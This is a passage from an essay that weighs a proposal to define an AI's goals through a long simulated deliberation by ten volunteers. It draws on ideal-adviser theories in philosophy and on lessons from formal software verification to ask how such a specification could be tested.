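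Most of these problems become smaller if P provides the environment. P could place the ten people in a town with gardens, a good library and many other residents, and give them no means of editing their own brains or building a superintelligence. Life in the simulation should generally stay fairly ordinary, because human judgment developed in ordinary surroundings and there may be no single correct way to extend it to very strange ones. But whoever writes P then has to choose how the ten will live for a thousand years, and that choice may influence y. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI* suggested to Ku that people's deepest norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that much depends on the status games they are playing. The town would have status games too, and some of these games make people want to freeze their views against any further reflection.

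The participants would also know that they are in a simulation. Christiano conceded that this might change their values, because someone who discovered that they were hypothetical would probably come to care more about hypothetical people. Someone else in the discussion added that if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people may eventually notice this and direct the AI to serve them instead of the humans outside the simulation.

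A proved deliberation is worse than Christiano's original proposal in one respect, because a prover has to run the whole simulation, whereas Christiano's AI might only reason about the person. If the ten simulated people are conscious, their boredom and fear are real, and the organizers are responsible for that suffering. It seems only decent to let them leave. But those who stay for a thousand years will then be unusually patient or committed, and they may not reach the conclusion the original ten would have reached.

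Everyone expects the ten to change their minds, so whoever writes P needs a way to tell learning from corruption. One suggestion is to ask whether a method of persuasion would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion. If an orator can convince the ten of anything, their agreement is little evidence for y. With simulated people, this can be tested by restoring them from a checkpoint, having the orator argue the other side, and comparing the results. But the test can be wrong in both directions. It would count people's attachment to whichever town they grow up in as corruption, though few would call that brainwashing. It would also miss corrupting ideas that work only because of what they say, as some may, since a version arguing for the opposite would fail.

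### Handing the problem to someone else

One critic on LessWrong, who wanted researchers to extrapolate human values directly, thought that improving the conditions missed the point. The critic caricatured the scheme as a single line of code combining two functions, one that makes a causal model of a researcher and one that queries the model for a solution to the problem. The critic objected that all the difficulty lies in those functions and that nobody has said how either works. To build an AI that was friendly to the worm *C. elegans*, the critic argued, people would study how worms make decisions, work out what they value, and find a way to combine the values of many worms. The critic saw no principled reason to treat humans differently, and added that anyone able to emulate a human brain would probably have nonhuman AI already.

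A defender replied that the indirect approach was the only one anybody had a promising way to pursue, and asked for a better one. The comparison with worms also seems weak. People, unlike worms, can consider whether they value the right things, and many of them care where such thinking would lead. Simulating that thinking is a natural way to respect this concern.

The critic is right that delegation explains nothing, and this matters for the specification gap. People often delegate questions they can't answer, but a patient who knows nothing about surgery can still look at how a surgeon's earlier patients have done. P's designers have no earlier thousand-year deliberations to look at. They also have no description of correct extrapolation to compare the run with, because they built P to avoid having to write one.

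### Why anyone should follow the advice

Philosophers have long studied a one-person version of the question of authority. According to *ideal-adviser theories*, what is good for someone is what a better-informed and more rational version of them would advise them to want. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the adviser is the same person, but fully and vividly informed about their situation and free from errors of reasoning. Michael Smith has a similar account of what people have reason to do. The ideal version has to be an adviser rather than a model to copy. For example, someone going to the cinema has good reason to look up the film's start time, but a fully informed version of them would already know it and have no wish to look it up.

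These theories give each person their own adviser, but for most people alive, y is the advice of ten strangers. Roderick Firth's *ideal observer* theory, from 1952, would fit this case better, because it ties right and wrong for everyone to the reactions of one fully informed and impartial judge. But then the ten must be impartial as well as well-informed, and any ten such judges ought to agree. Choosing volunteers by lot does not guarantee impartiality or agreement.

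David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealize at all. It makes sense to put a new battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong. In the same way, giving ten people rest, books and a thousand years makes sense if there is an independent moral truth for them to find. If their conclusion itself makes y right, Enoch thinks, there is no principled reason to prefer well-rested people to exhausted ones, and whoever designed the procedure just likes the rested people's answers better.

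The best reply may be Sobel's (2009) *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream they like most might clear their palate between flavors, avoid starting right after brushing their teeth, and taste blind so that nobody steers them toward a favorite. There is no truth about the best flavor apart from the person's tastes, but there are facts about what each flavor is like, and these precautions help the person take them in. A desire that rests on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not really a desire for that thing. Sobel also denies that only actual desires can represent a person. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and don't feel that the desires they form afterward belong to somebody else. Enoch was not persuaded and published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

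Sobel's reply justifies some parts of P much better than others. It supports the library, and anything else that gives the participants an accurate impression of the possible futures. It doesn't directly support voting, taking turns, or continuing for a thousand years after everyone knows the facts. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't give an accurate impression.

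There are reasons to doubt that it can. In the 1980s and 1990s David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel himself all argued that no one could have an accurate picture of every life open to them. Sobel's example was a first kiss. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would have to experience them, but after one of them the rest would no longer be first kisses. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies four of Sobel's objections from 1994 to extrapolated volition:

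- A person's ideal version at one time may give different advice from their ideal version at another. In the simulation, a volunteer might favor y in year 400 and reject it in year 1,000.
- If the adviser lives many lives in turn, with amnesia between them, and then remembers them all at once, the memories may not show what each life was like from the inside.
- Recovering all those memories might drive the adviser insane.
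- An adviser used to a far better existence might think ordinary human life so poor that the person would be better off dead.

The essay responds by proposing a parliament in which many versions of the person develop along different paths, then vote and trade with one another, so no single mind has to live every life. This deals with the first three objections, at least for anyone who wants a useful guide to what people value rather than a definition of value. The essay acknowledges that no member could compare its own life with all the others, and that if most paths led to madness, the mad members would outvote the rest.

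Yudkowsky addresses the last objection in comments. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, so an adviser at a much higher level would see ordinary life as a terrible loss. Judging outcomes directly, instead of as gains and losses, would remove this distortion. Another commenter thought the obvious advice would be to raise the person to the adviser's level. Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. For example, a version of Yudkowsky addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but that would not be a reason to provide it.

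Some lives are easy to compare. A reply in *Against utilitarianism* compares Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Anyone can tell which day is better without living both. The ten could probably rule out terrible futures with confidence, even if they could not rank the good ones.

### When reasonable idealizations disagree

Some philosophers who are drawn to the idea that idealized attitudes determine value doubt that everyone who reflected well would reach the same conclusions. If they are right, the details of P matter. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic, but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist regards it as brainwashing before reading it and as an insight afterward. Somebody has to decide whether the novel goes into the library, and the ideal of full information doesn't help, because the altruist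 already knows what the book would do.

The worry grows as the adviser becomes less like the person it advises. Your own extrapolated self, with a brain the size of a galaxy, might recommend filling the universe with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and say that choosing a world of puppies playing in the grass instead would be a dreadful mistake. If it could not explain its reasons to you, you could not tell whether it had discovered something precious or gone wrong long ago.

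Letting the volunteers choose the procedure doesn't ensure that it is the right one, because their present preferences about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. They may be unable to resolve a conflict, just as a group that can't agree on a voting system can't settle the matter by a vote. If they choose as their idealized selves would, P needs another idealization to define those selves. The ten volunteers' approval of P at the end isn't enough either, since thorough enough brainwashing would also leave its victims grateful for it. The deliberation also has no natural limit on its size or length, since if ten people deliberating for a thousand years is good, a hundred people deliberating for a million years seems better.

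Defenders can hope that these differences fade and that most sensible procedures lead to similar conclusions. They can also accept some vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, and a theory that gave a precise number would be suspect. Sensible procedures may at least agree about what to reject. For example, hardly any version of a person, however idealized, would want to turn the universe into helium. But P will output a definite y even where the idea it formalizes has no definite answer, unless it is written to allow "undecided" as an output.

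Someone with no firm views about the question can rationally defer even without knowing whether good procedures converge. If they do, people who defer gain a great deal, and if they don't, every outcome is as good as any other, so nothing is lost. But someone who is already sure that slavery is wrong risks losing that conviction to a fairly arbitrary result. They could reasonably choose a more conservative P that leaves a few convictions fixed and lets the ten work on the rest. Or they could treat y as advice, to accept or reject after reading the reasons. A proof of execution is just as useful to someone who wants trustworthy advice as to someone who wants an authority.

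### What proofs can contribute to testing P

Formal methods can still help a good deal with the specification, most directly by proving that P has properties it was meant to have. For a script of a few thousand lines, one could use a proof assistant to prove that the voting rule treats all ten participants alike, or that the program never changes a participant's memory except by giving them something to perceive. Such a theorem would hold for every run, whatever the participants say.

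Each theorem is about a formal statement, and a person has to judge whether that statement expresses what was meant. For example, "nobody silences anyone" might become "every participant receives equal time to speak in every session". A procedure could satisfy this perfectly while one participant, afraid of the others, spends the time agreeing with them. Adding a condition about fear would require defining fear in terms of the state of a simulated brain, and somebody would then have to judge that definition. Proving more theorems can make it harder for mistakes to go unnoticed, but a person must always judge whether the formal statements match the informal idea.

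The organizers could also vary P and prove every run. They might try three speaking orders, three libraries, three lengths and three ways of building the person-models, which makes 81 combinations. Running all 81 with the small panel of language models would cost a few dollars. The results would show which of these choices change the verdict. If only the library does, reviewers can focus on the library.

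Suppose the organizers draw 20 variants at random from a large published family, and all 20 reach y. They can then be 95% confident that at least 86% of the family would reach y, because if the true share were lower, the chance of 20 out of 20 would be less than

> 0.86^20 ≈ 5%.

With 300 unanimous variants, the figure rises to 99%, but it applies only to the chosen family of variants. If they all rely on the same kind of brain scan, and the scans miss something important about compassion, the variants will agree because they share that flaw. "Reach y" also needs a definition when the conclusions are long texts. Two panels may recommend "freedom" and mean different things by it, so the program that decides whether they agree is another specification to check.

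The deliberators are well placed to notice faults. P could let them report that the question makes no sense, that the library is missing something, or that they no longer trust their own thinking, and the authors could then fix the fault and start again. Reports from the first few years would be easiest to judge, because the participants would still resemble the volunteers. Later reports need more caution, since participants whose values have drifted may report that everything is fine. As a check, P could have fresh copies of the volunteers, as they were on the day of the scan, review the record of a later year and report whether they can follow it and still approve. The living volunteers could do the same.

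These reports can't reveal that the models lack some part of a volunteer's conscience, because the ten and their fresh copies would all lack it. Only the living volunteers could notice. The proposal would also need a rule for when a complaint is serious enough to stop the run. Without one, whoever runs P could restart it whenever they disliked where the discussion was going.

### What would count as a known case

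Programmers face a milder version of this problem whenever they verify ordinary software. Suppose a specification says only that a sorting program must return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. The programmers can find the omission by checking an input whose correct output they know, such as 3, 1, 2, which should become 1, 2, 3. They then add the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

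Verified software has also failed because its specification described an idealized machine. Jackson (2008) mentions binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. The usual version finds the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. Programmers had published proofs that it was correct, and the proofs were sound for integers of unlimited size. But on a computer whose largest whole number is about 2.1 billion, adding 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion gives a negative result, and the program fails. Jackson's talk, which is about the hazards of verification, also lists tools that check only small cases and tests that leave parts of a program uncovered.

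These mistakes came to light because there was a clear idea of the right result. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chess in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. Telling a programmer to make the computer play "good moves" is no help, but the rules of chess define a win exactly. That gives the programmer something to approximate, even though finding the best moves would take more computing power than anyone has. Moral reflection has no such definition of success. The engineering experience might also count against specifying an AI's goals through people at all. *AI Alignment at Which Abstraction Level* draws on formal verification at scale to argue that putting humans at the center of an alignment specification is a risky design. A person-model is an awkward component because it is part of what P means and nobody can read it.

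P's authors would have to make do with partial substitutes:

| Test | Where the expected answer comes from | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten volunteers discuss a question for a month, and their models do the same | The living group | Models that reason or argue differently from the volunteers | Anything that takes longer than a month |
| The library contains a planted false fact or a subtle fallacy | The testers who planted it | Participants who accept whatever they read | Faulty values |
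| Participants work on hard factual questions with known answers | Mathematics or later events | Discussions that make people less accurate | Faulty values |
| P asks whether to torture people for fun | Nearly everyone alive | Gross failures | Errors on questions that divide people |
| Participants with the outlook and knowledge of 1700 discuss slavery | Present moral opinion | Procedures that entrench the prejudices of their time | Prejudices that present people still have |

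The test about slavery is the most relevant, because it checks whether P can improve on its starting point. It is also the hardest to do fairly. No brain scans exist from 1700, and a language model that imitates people of that period was probably trained on the views of later generations, so it may repeat the modern answer without having reasoned its way there. The test also assumes that the modern answer is right. Hardly anyone doubts that here, but the more confident people are about a case, the less it resembles the questions the ten are meant to settle.

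Authors who revise P until it passes every test may end up with a procedure that repeats their own opinions. Keeping some test cases secret until they have registered P would help. They should also say in advance what they will do if P fails a moral case. If they reject every P whose answers differ from theirs, the deliberation can never correct them on those questions, and if they accept every difference as a discovery, the tests can't reveal a fault.
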